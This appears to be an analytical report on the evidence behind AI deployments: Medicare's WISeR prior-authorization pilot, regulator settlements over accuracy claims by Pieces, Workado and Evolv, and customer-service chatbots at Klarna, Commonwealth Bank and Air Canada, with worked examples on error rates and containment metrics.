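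Applicants had to show that they could apply Medicare's coverage rules, had clinical expertise and had used similar technology for other insurers. CMS announced the winners on 6 November 2025, eight weeks before the start. In its public account, CMS mentions testing whether the vendors' websites were ready, but not whether their decisions were right. Hanson points out in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS already required prior authorization for a few hospital procedures, including implanted spinal stimulators. It could have given the vendors past requests and compared their answers with those of human reviewers.

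At least one vendor told CMS that its software was not ready. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued the agency for records in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages of them in September. In those records, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, warned about a month before the launch that its software lacked some functions and that it had not fully tested the rest. It blamed changing requirements and too little time for testing with doctors' offices. Since CMS would not postpone the start, Innovaccer wrote, "auto-affirming is the only path available", meaning that it would approve every request until the software was complete. While that lasted, doctors in Ohio still did the paperwork for prior authorization, but their requests got no actual review.

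### Payment from savings

CMS reimburses its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews. It pays the WISeR vendors a percentage of the spending their reviews prevent, so they earn nothing from an approval. The agency argues that its other terms discourage wrong denials. A vendor bears the cost of every resubmission but can earn only one payment per patient. It loses that payment if someone successfully appeals the denied claim, and it earns less if its quality score is low.

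EFF found in the agency's reporting guide that this last penalty, for a low score, reduces payments by only 5% to 10%. In an invented example, a vendor reviews 1,000 requests for a $20,000 treatment, 200 of which break Medicare's rules, and receives 10% of the savings. If it denies exactly those 200, it earns $400,000. If it also wrongly denies 100 others, and 40 of those requests are later approved, it earns $520,000 from the remaining 260 denials. The maximum penalty lowers this to $468,000, still $68,000 more than it would earn by being accurate.

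With a 10% penalty, a vendor of any share size earns more, despite the penalty, once the wrong denials that stand exceed about 11% of the correct ones. The example leaves out the cost of handling resubmissions and the risk of expulsion, which may worry a company more than losing a tenth of its fees. It therefore shows only that the quality adjustment is too weak on its own to stop vendors from wrongly denying care, not that they do so.

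Taking back a vendor's payment after an appeal also offers limited protection. If a patient gives up after a denial, or the doctor will not operate without approval, there is never a claim to appeal, and the vendor keeps its share.

### The first three months

CMS found problems quickly. Between January and March it sent warnings to four of the six vendors, which became public in October when Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, released another 800 pages. Hanson describes the letters:

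| Vendor | State | What CMS objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases still waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Website due on 5 January still not working after an extension to 5 February |

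The other two companies, Cohere Health and Humata Health, appear with these four in a records request by EFF (2026).

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter, which had joined about a month after the others, said its problems were technical, had not affected clinical review and were over by the end of February.

EFF says CMS placed Virtix under a corrective action plan, but in the letters Hanson read, CMS demanded one from Innovaccer. CMS may have required plans from both.

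The records also show that two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. These figures are troubling, but they count requests, not patients. Suppose 1,000 patients need approval, and 300 get it on the first attempt, 300 on the second and 300 on the third, while 100 are denied all three times. The vendor would have issued 1,200 denials and only 900 approvals, although 90% of the patients were eventually approved. Unlike the total number of denials, the approval rate on first submission (30% in this example) shows how much delay and paperwork the system creates, and the final approval rate shows how many patients go without.

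Michael Edgerly's case shows why both rates matter. Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman in Washington, could not drive or leave the house because of back pain. A table of final outcomes would count his case as a success because Virtix approved his steroid injection on 30 March, but Virtix had first denied it on 4 March, and the approval came more than seven weeks after the first application.

The best-known figures on waiting times also come from Washington State. In April, the University of Washington's medical system reported that both urgent and routine requests took an average of 15 to 20 days to be answered, and that almost 100 of its patients were waiting for injections. The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, which said that procedures that used to be completed within about two weeks were now taking four to eight weeks.

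Neither source is neutral, because Senator Maria Cantwell, who published both sets of figures, wants to end the programme, and the hospitals bear the cost of its paperwork. The university system's figures for approval times before WISeR, one day for urgent requests and three for routine ones, also look doubtful. Traditional Medicare seldom required approval for these services, and the figures are identical to the time limits that the senator's report gives for WISeR itself, so they may be required times rather than measured ones. But the waits reported under WISeR are plausible, because the agency's own status reports show many late answers, and one request went unanswered for 83 days.

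### Which faults were the AI's

Most of the documented failures had little to do with artificial intelligence. A broken website or an unsent letter would cause the same delay if humans made every decision. Virtix's website showed a request's progress only to the employee who had submitted it, so a case could stall when that employee was away.

Passing requests between contractors caused some of the delay. While a vendor's website was closed, doctors had to send requests to the regional contractor, which forwarded them to the vendor and later relayed the decision. CMS warned that this could take longer than 72 hours because its time limit covered only the vendor's part. A vendor could meet the limit even if the patient waited longer.

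In March, doctors' offices in Ohio reported patients crying in pain during delays, and one office had waited more than a month and a half for the tracking number that must accompany a claim. People with bad experiences are more likely to fill in a feedback form, so these accounts do not show how common such waits were. But if Innovaccer was still approving every request automatically, its AI's judgment cannot have caused the delays.

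Of the reported problems, the "denial patterns" at Virtix are the most likely to reflect faulty decisions. Hospitals in Washington also said that denials were often inconsistent with clinical criteria and lacked clear reasons. The software might have misread records, clinicians might have approved its suggestions too readily, or both might have applied the rules strictly to requests with missing documents. The number of denials isn't enough to tell which happened, so an auditor would need to see what the software recommended in each case, what the clinician decided and what the patient's record contained.

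### The agency's case

Some of the targeted treatments do little for many of the patients who get them. CMS gives keyhole surgery for knee arthritis as an example, and argues that unnecessary procedures cost money and expose patients to pain, bleeding and infection. Officials also said that prior authorization can reduce fraud, though doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

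Spending on skin substitutes is the strongest financial argument for the trial. Traditional Medicare spent $510 million on them in 2019 and $10.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026). By 2024, skin substitutes made up 83% of spending on the services chosen for WISeR. Inspectors had also found unusual billing and several cases of fraud.

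But most of that growth came from prices. The average price per treatment rose from $2,300 to $21,200, while the share of patients receiving one did not quite double. Prior authorization can stop a treatment, but it doesn't lower the price. On the day WISeR began, CMS introduced a fixed national price of about $127 per square centimetre, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. CMS expects this change, which doesn't involve AI, to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%. WISeR does not cover skin substitutes in states that lack a local coverage policy for them.

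The other WISeR services cost $2.0 billion nationwide in 2024, hardly more than in 2019. About a fifth of the patients who received any WISeR service lived in the six states, so the trial covers very roughly $400 million of this spending a year.

### Effects on how much care patients received

The first study of the programme's effects appeared in October 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University used a large database of health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country. University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* reports that in the first half of 2026, use of steroid injections in the six states was 15% lower than trends elsewhere would predict, and use of the other targeted services was about 20% lower.

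Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the unadjusted changes:

| | WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other WISeR services | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for WISeR but not included | −2% | +5% |

Much of the estimated effect on injections comes from their increase in other states, so it depends on the assumption that injections would otherwise have increased in the WISeR states too. The last row is meant to check this kind of assumption, since the programme could not have caused a change there. The researchers found no significant change, which is reassuring, but the check is probably weak because it covers only the two services that CMS had postponed, deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure. Together they account for less than 1% of the spending that KFF analysed. CMS postponed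 them "to allow additional time for operational readiness", according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

Levin-Scherz's title assumes the missing care was of low value. Neprash says the study cannot show whether it was wasteful or necessary. The timing also suggests that some patients were waiting rather than permanently refused. The drop in injections was about 21% in the first quarter, when websites were closed and letters went unsent, and about 9% in the second. The drop in other services shrank only from 21% to 18%. Barnett, quoted in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), thinks doctors may be adapting quickly and wonders whether the extra work is worthwhile if it changes little about who gets care.

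The study measures the effect of the whole programme, not of the AI alone. Separate results for Ohio would help separate the two. If use also fell there while Innovaccer was approving every request, paperwork alone was enough to discourage treatment.

### The programme in Congress

In May 2026 GAO decided that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule, which the health department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The department had argued that the notice was only guidance. The decision did not stop the programme or consider whether the reviews were accurate. But it gave opponents a special procedure for overturning WISeR, and a week later Democrats introduced resolutions in both chambers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *House and Senate Democrats move to overturn CMS’ WISeR AI prior auth*. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up repeal.

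Some Republicans have also opposed the programme. The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee voted in September 2025 and again in June 2026 to bar spending on it, but neither ban became law. In early December, WISeR was still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December. Democrats asked CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*), and they take control of both chambers in January.

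CMS has said it may add services and regions. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained mentions cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Delays like those in early 2026 would be much more dangerous for patients who need these services.

### What a staged start would have shown

CMS chose the six states partly because it could compare them with others, and the October study used that comparison well. But prior authorization, AI review and payment from savings all began in those states at the same time, so comparing states cannot separate their effects.

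CMS could first have run a silent trial, in which each vendor reviewed real cases while Medicare went on paying as before. Independent clinicians would have judged a sample of the cases without knowing the vendor's decisions. A random sample of 400 denials is enough to estimate the share of wrong ones to within about five percentage points. If Virtix's denials were faulty, CMS would have learned this before they affected any patient in Washington.

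CMS could then have opened the system to randomly chosen medical practices in each state. Sending some requests to clinicians with AI and others to clinicians without it would have shown what the AI adds. Paying some vendors a fixed fee per review would have shown whether earning a share of the savings leads vendors to deny more requests. Only a live stage could have shown how doctors respond, for example by resubmitting requests or no longer offering a treatment.

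Published acceptance criteria would have let everyone see when a vendor was ready for the next stage. CMS might have required a working website, a complete decision letter within 72 hours of the doctor's first submission in 95% of cases, and a maximum share of wrong denials in a blind audit. Innovaccer would have failed the first requirement before the launch. Genzeon and Zyter would probably have failed the second within weeks, and far fewer patients would have been affected.

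Waiting would also have cost money if the care that WISeR prevents is mostly wasteful. Cutting spending of roughly $400 million a year by 15% to 20% would save $60 million to $80 million a year before CMS pays the vendors. The savings lost to a three-month delay for testing would therefore have been at most $15 million to $20 million, which is modest for a programme due to run for six years.

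## Advertised accuracy figures that regulators challenged

CMS never said how many wrong denials it would tolerate from its vendors, so there was no figure to hold them to. Other companies do advertise figures, and in 2024 and 2025 US regulators settled with three companies over accuracy claims. Pieces Technologies makes software that summarises hospital records, Workado sold a detector of AI-written text, and Evolv makes weapon scanners that many schools use. None of the three admitted wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the regulators' allegations.

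### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against deceptive business practices and expects advertisers to have adequate evidence for their claims before making them. In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the FTC alleged that Workado's accuracy figure was false or misleading, or that the company lacked adequate evidence for it at the time. Advertising a figure without such evidence can break the law even if the figure is correct.

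The FTC's *Decision and Order* on Workado defines what counts as adequate evidence for a claim. Qualified people must have run the tests objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as reliable. The evidence must also be good enough, plentiful enough and recent enough to support the claim in light of everything else known, so a company cannot cite its best result and ignore the rest. Workado must meet this standard each time it repeats a claim, so last year's test may not be enough for a product that changes often.

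### Pieces and its hallucination rate

Pieces, a Dallas company, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two limits are equal. The company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so at the advertised rate fewer than about 54 would contain a severe hallucination.

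In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found these figures "likely inaccurate". At least four large Texas hospitals were using the software.

A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company picked summaries at random and used a second AI system to compare them with the medical records and flag any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged summaries. Random selection is sound, but the explanation did not include the number of summaries checked, and the claim depends heavily on that number.

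To support a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 notes without finding a severe error, or about 474,000 if it found one. The first figure comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent checks all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n checks without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n. After 300 such checks, for example, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

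Pieces had produced enough summaries for such a test, but reading them would have taken a lot of time. A doctor who spent five minutes on each of 300,000 notes would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. An AI checker would save most of that time, but it would count a note as clean whenever it missed a severe error. If it caught only half of the severe errors, the company would need 600,000 clean notes instead of 300,000.

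*Fact-Controlled Diagnosis* gives some reason to worry about this.

*Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) found that general-purpose detectors struggle to spot hallucinations in clinical summaries. Pieces spent several years building its own system, which may do better, but a hospital would need to know how many errors that system misses. The study planted errors by removing facts from conversations between patients and clinicians, so that summaries would contain statements the conversations no longer supported. A company could run its checker on errors planted this way and count how many it finds, although natural errors may be harder to spot.

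The definition of "severe" matters just as much. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown et al., 2025) reported a hallucination rate of 1.47% and classed 44% of the hallucinations as major. Counting only the major ones would cut the rate to about 0.65%. Abridge, another clinical-notes company, grades unsupported claims by their degree of support in the transcript and by their severity. A company with such a scheme could report a rate that counts every questionable inference, or only serious contradictions.

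The invented figures below show how the two choices combine. They are the errors found in 100,000 summaries, on the assumption that the AI checker catches a fifth of the errors of each kind:

| What counts as an error | Doctors read every summary | Doctors read only flagged summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Any unsupported statement | 1,000 | 200 |
| A statement that could change treatment | 100 | 20 |
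| A statement that could cause death or lasting harm | 5 | 1 |

The same software could therefore have an error rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Readers can also lose track of the definition. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports the advertised figure as an "error rate", without the word "severe".

The settlement lasts five years and carries no financial penalty. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the figure. It must also tell customers what data and models its products use, and what the products' intended uses and known risks are.

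Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that its rate was accurate, and objected that the industry had no standard way to classify hallucinations in summaries of hospital care. The objection seems fair, since *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis, 2026) still described structured methods for assessing such risks as limited. But without a shared standard, a hospital can't interpret a severity rate unless the company publishes its own definition. Texas announced no error rate of its own, and the attorney general's office did not answer Healthcare Dive's questions about how it had investigated. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the advertised figure was wrong, or by how much.

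### Workado's text detector

The Workado case is easier to judge because the test results were public. The company advertised that its detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a human or an AI had written a text. It said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material. For about a year, Workado charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. The company also advertised that the detector worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

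The advertised 98.3% came from a test on academic text by the students who developed the model. They had also published results for non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written samples.

The FTC itself later confused these measures in its April 2025 press release, which gives 53% as the detector's "accuracy rate". In the complaint, that figure is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it caught. If half of the test texts were AI-written and both results came from the same test, the detector correctly cleared about 96% of the human-written ones, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The FTC's comparison with a coin toss is therefore fair only as a description of how well the detector catches AI-written text.

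Workado could have found the problem in an afternoon by testing its detector on 200 samples of AI-generated text. It sold tools for creating marketing copy with AI, so it could easily have produced them. A detector that caught 98% would flag about 196 samples, and one that caught 53% would flag about 106.

Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and Law360 could not reach it for comment (*FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*, 2025). The final order of August 2025 imposes no fine, but Workado must email its subscribers about the settlement and substantiate any future claim about how well its detectors work. It must also keep the test data, records of how it separated training and test data, and its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the expected uses, which would have been hard to give for a test on research abstracts.

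Buyers may not see the evidence behind Workado's accuracy claims. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish the detector's performance on its website. The FTC declined, saying that the order already dealt with the conduct. Its earlier analysis of the proposed order said Workado would have to post a statement of the supporting evidence online, but the final order doesn't require this, though it still refers to such a provision by title. The Texas settlement is more useful to customers in this respect because it requires Pieces to explain its metrics to them.

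### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv's Express scanner uses electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry through it. More than 800 schools in 40 states used it. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed the scanner would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. Evolv had also advertised that the scanner would cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In the complaint, which EFF quotes, the FTC described the distinction from metal detectors as mere marketing, because the scanners detect only metal.

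As evidence, Evolv cited a report from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, and called the centre "a trusted, fully independent third party". According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reports that the scanner detected 53% of the knives in the test, and none of some types, but that the public version of the report left this out. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* reports that in a 2021 test at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, the scanners missed two small handguns and caught 58% of knives.

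In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a school's Evolv scanner had reportedly failed to detect. Officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If half the harmless entrants set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 of them by hand each morning, which would leave little of the promised staff savings. Each of Evolv's promises may have been roughly true at some sensitivity setting, but a school needs them all to be true at the same one. Vendors should report missed weapons and false alarms at the same setting.

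A court approved the settlement in December 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no penalty, but it must now have evidence for its claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs and test results. Some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them. Evolv Technology's *Evolv Announces Resolution of FTC Inquiry* (2024) reported that this affected about 237 scanners, or 4% of those installed.

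Schools that had first tried the scanner for at least 30 days could not cancel, presumably because they had seen how it worked. But an ordinary pilot reveals false alarms much better than missed weapons, since few students bring weapons and staff may never learn about the ones the scanner misses. To measure misses, a school has to send testers through with hidden weapons. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 passes without a miss to show that the scanner misses fewer than 1 in 100. It would need far fewer to show that the scanner misses many knives. If the scanner detects 58% of them, ten passes would almost certainly include a miss.

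Evolv said that the inquiry concerned "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the scanner's core effectiveness. That account is generous to the company, because the FTC alleged that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. However, the FTC did not ask Evolv to withdraw the product. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports that many customers stayed, and quotes the computer scientist Rachel Greenstadt as saying that the technology's gains are real but that "there's still a big gap between the promises and the reality". Customer satisfaction is weak evidence about missed weapons, for the same reason that a pilot is.

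The commissioners disagreed about whether the FTC could let schools cancel their contracts. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) supported the deception charge but argued that the FTC had no authority to rewrite contracts under the provision it was using. Ferguson thought the agency was just within its authority because the order only stopped future payments. In 2021 the Supreme Court had ruled that the FTC could not use this provision to recover money for past deception, so even schools that cancelled got no refund for past payments.

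### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FTC has since reconsidered some of its AI cases. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, change or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools. Inside Privacy describes this as the first such step under the plan and reports that the FTC no longer believed the facts alleged against Rytr showed a violation of the law. The agency said it would keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", according to Wiggin and Dana.

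The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC acts less often over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them, the subject of the Workado and Evolv orders. The FTC's case pages mention no reopening of either order. The FTC gave the Workado order final approval a month after the Action Plan came out, under Ferguson, by then its chairman.

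In May 2026 the FTC acted against three marketing companies over an AI tool called "Active Listening". DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the thirteenth case since 2024 over misleading AI claims, and notes that seven of the latest eight involved marketing to other businesses. Companies that buy AI systems are therefore getting some of the protection usually associated with consumers.

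That protection seldom gets customers much money back. In 2026 the startup Air AI settled allegations that it had misled small businesses about earnings, growth and refunds. The court order included an $18 million judgment, but CFO Dive reports that the operators will pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the full amount.

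## Customer-service chatbots at Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Air Canada

Pieces, Workado and Evolv got into trouble over figures they gave to customers. When a company installs a chatbot to answer its own customers, it usually makes the readiness claim itself. It may tell investors that the chatbot saves money, tell staff that it has replaced their jobs, or put it on its website, which implies that people can rely on the answers. The company also holds nearly all the data that could be used to test the claim.

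### Containment and resolution

Companies often judge a customer-service chatbot by its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a human, which software can count automatically. The resolution rate, the share of customers whose problem the chatbot solved, is harder to measure because someone has to find out what happened after the chat closed. A customer who closes the window may have got an answer, given up or gone to look for a phone number, and all three count as contained.

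In an invented example, 10,000 customers contact a bank each month. Of these, 6,000 have simple questions that take staff two minutes each, and 4,000 have hard ones that take 12 minutes. The bank then sends everyone to a chatbot first:

| What happens | Customers | Staff hours before the chatbot | Staff hours with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers a simple question | 6,000 | 200 | 0 |
| The chatbot transfers a hard question to staff | 2,000 | 400 | 400 |
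| The chatbot fails on a hard question and the customer phones later | 2,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

The containment rate is 80%, because only 2,000 chats end in a transfer. The resolution rate is 60%, and the bank saves 20% of its staff time. A manager who took 80% containment to mean 80% less work would keep enough staff for 200 hours of work when the bank needs 800. Repeat calls account for 400 hours of the 600-hour shortfall. The other 200 come from transfers, which take twice as long as the old average because the chatbot handles the easy questions.

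If the 2,000 customers who phoned had given up instead, the bank would have saved 60% of its staff time, and the chatbot would have looked much better without helping any more customers.

The team that runs the chatbot might never notice the repeat calls, because they go to another department. To find them, the bank has to match customers across chat, phone, email and branches. Even then, comparing the chatbot's customers with those who reached staff would be unfair, because staff get the harder questions. The bank could solve this by sending a random tenth of customers straight to staff. It could then compare the share of each group that made contact again within a month, the share whose problem was solved, and the staff time used per customer.

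### Klarna's assistant

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna published figures for its OpenAI-powered assistant, which had been live worldwide for a month. The assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. Klarna said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents and resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from 11. Repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its financial results by $40 million, according to Fortune (2024).

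The two-thirds share measures how much work Klarna gave the assistant, not how well the assistant did it. The drop in repeat inquiries is better evidence of that, since customers with unsolved problems tend to come back. To interpret the drop, an outsider would need to know whether Klarna counted people who came back by phone or email, and how long it waited for them. After only a month, Klarna could not have waited long, and a refund dispute can take weeks to resurface.

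Klarna's figure of 700 agents is hard to reconcile with 11 minutes per conversation. At that length, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, but 700 people working 160 hours a month provide only 112,000, or just under three minutes per conversation. This may be reasonable, because human agents often handle several chats at once and customers spend part of the 11 minutes typing or waiting. But the lower figure could also mean that the assistant mostly got quick questions. In that case, the fall from 11 minutes to two would partly reflect easier questions, and equal satisfaction would be less impressive.

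In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising customer service, and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always choose to speak to a human.

Klarna kept the assistant and continued to expand its use, although some commentators took the chief executive's remarks as proof that it had failed. In November 2025 the company said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The remarks and the expansion both make sense if the assistant handles routine questions well but Klarna cut too much of the human service that other customers needed. Neither the remarks nor the savings show how much quality fell, or for which kinds of problem. The $40 million forecast came after one month of use, and the admission about quality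 came more than a year later. A company sees lower wage costs almost at once, but may take much longer to notice that badly served customers are leaving.

Comparing Klarna's figures over time also requires checking which product they describe. In November 2026 the company opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that finds and buys products for the user, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). It shares the name Klarna AI-assistant with the customer-service tool, so the usage figures for one could easily be mistaken for those of the other.

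### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, used a similar claim to justify cutting jobs. In June 2025 it introduced a voice bot that asked callers what they needed and passed them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bot also identified callers and handled balance checks. In July the bank announced it would cut 45 call-centre jobs and said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (MPA's *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe*).

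Even if that figure was right, it would not justify 45 job cuts by itself. It comes to about 44 avoided calls a week for each job, so in a 38-hour week each call would have had to take up more than 50 minutes of staff time. At an assumed ten minutes per call, the saving would be about 330 hours a week, or roughly nine jobs. The bank may also have counted other savings, since a bot that identifies callers shortens the calls that still reach staff.

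The reduction was also small compared with the bank's total call volume. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the contact centre took about 50,000 calls a day. If that figure covers the same phone lines, 2,000 calls a week is less than 1% of the total. Ordinary weekly changes in call volume could easily hide a reduction of that size or be mistaken for one.

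The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that members called Commonwealth Bank's claimed reduction in calls "an outright lie". They said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, complaining that the bank would not be open about call volumes. The union relied on its members' accounts, not call records, but overtime and team leaders answering phones are good signs that a call centre is short of staff, whatever the bot's statistics show.

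In August the bank reversed the cuts. According to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the bank apologised and let the 45 employees choose whether to stay in their jobs, move to another role or leave.

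The bot may still have reduced calls. If it removed 2,000 a week while other causes added 5,000, the bank's claim about the bot would be true, but the bank would still need more staff than before. Whether it could do without 45 people depended on the total workload, which it could have assessed by tracking total calls, waiting times and overtime for several months before deciding. The delay would have cost the wages of 45 people in a workforce of more than 40,000. The bank also had about 220 unfilled frontline jobs in retail banking when it put the 45 under review, so it could have offered transfers first.

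The bank has continued to automate customer service. Its current system, which it developed with Microsoft, handles more than two million voice and messaging conversations a month. Microsoft describes about 84.6% of customers' automated chats in May 2026 as "resolved end-to-end in the messaging channel". The last four words suggest that this figure may be closer to a containment rate than a resolution rate. It would be a resolution rate only if the bank had checked that those customers did not then phone or visit a branch about the same problem. The figure is also not independent evidence, because Microsoft sells the technology and the bank is its partner in the project.

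The bank is also spending A$140 million to better connect its digital, phone and branch services and to provide specialist help with complex problems (Willing, 2026, *CommBank Invests AU$140MN in Human Support for Complex Customer Service Needs*). If the new connections let the bank follow a customer from one channel to another, it could publish the share of messaging customers who make contact again within a week, which would be much more informative than the 84.6%.

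### Air Canada's wrong answer

Repeat contacts reveal many unsolved problems, but a customer who gets a confident wrong answer may leave satisfied. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers and left satisfied with a wrong answer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes part of the reply, which said that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

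This was wrong because the airline did not accept applications after travel. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that stated the correct policy. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought tickets between Vancouver and Toronto, and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link, and the airline still did not pay.

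Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which treated it as negligent misrepresentation. This meant asking whether Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, whether it had carelessly given misleading information, and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada made three arguments:

- It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.
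- It argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other.
- It relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but did not submit the relevant part. The tribunal therefore found that it had not proved this defence.

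The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and an airline that submitted its contract might do better. But under the tribunal's reasoning, a company that presents a chatbot as a source of answers would have difficulty blaming customers for believing it.

The decision does not establish that the chatbot hallucinated, though people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. Moffatt used it more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may well have been an older system that returned prewritten text. Someone may have written the policy wrongly, which would have misled the customer just the same.

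Moffatt's chat would probably have counted as a success in a containment rate. Moffatt got an answer and bought a ticket the same day. The problem surfaced six days later in a refund application, which the people monitoring the chatbot may never have seen. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the day of the chat to ask how large the discount would be, but there is no evidence that the agent mentioned the deadline. A count of repeat contacts would have included that call but would not have revealed the mistake.

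A simple test before launch would have worked better. Air Canada had the correct policy on its website, so it could have written a few questions about each policy and compared the chatbot's answers with the relevant pages. It would have needed to repeat the test whenever the policies or the chatbot changed. For a modern chatbot that words its answers differently each time, the company would also have to ask each question many times and in many forms, because one correct answer does not show that the next customer will get the same one.

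### Independent evidence of a benefit

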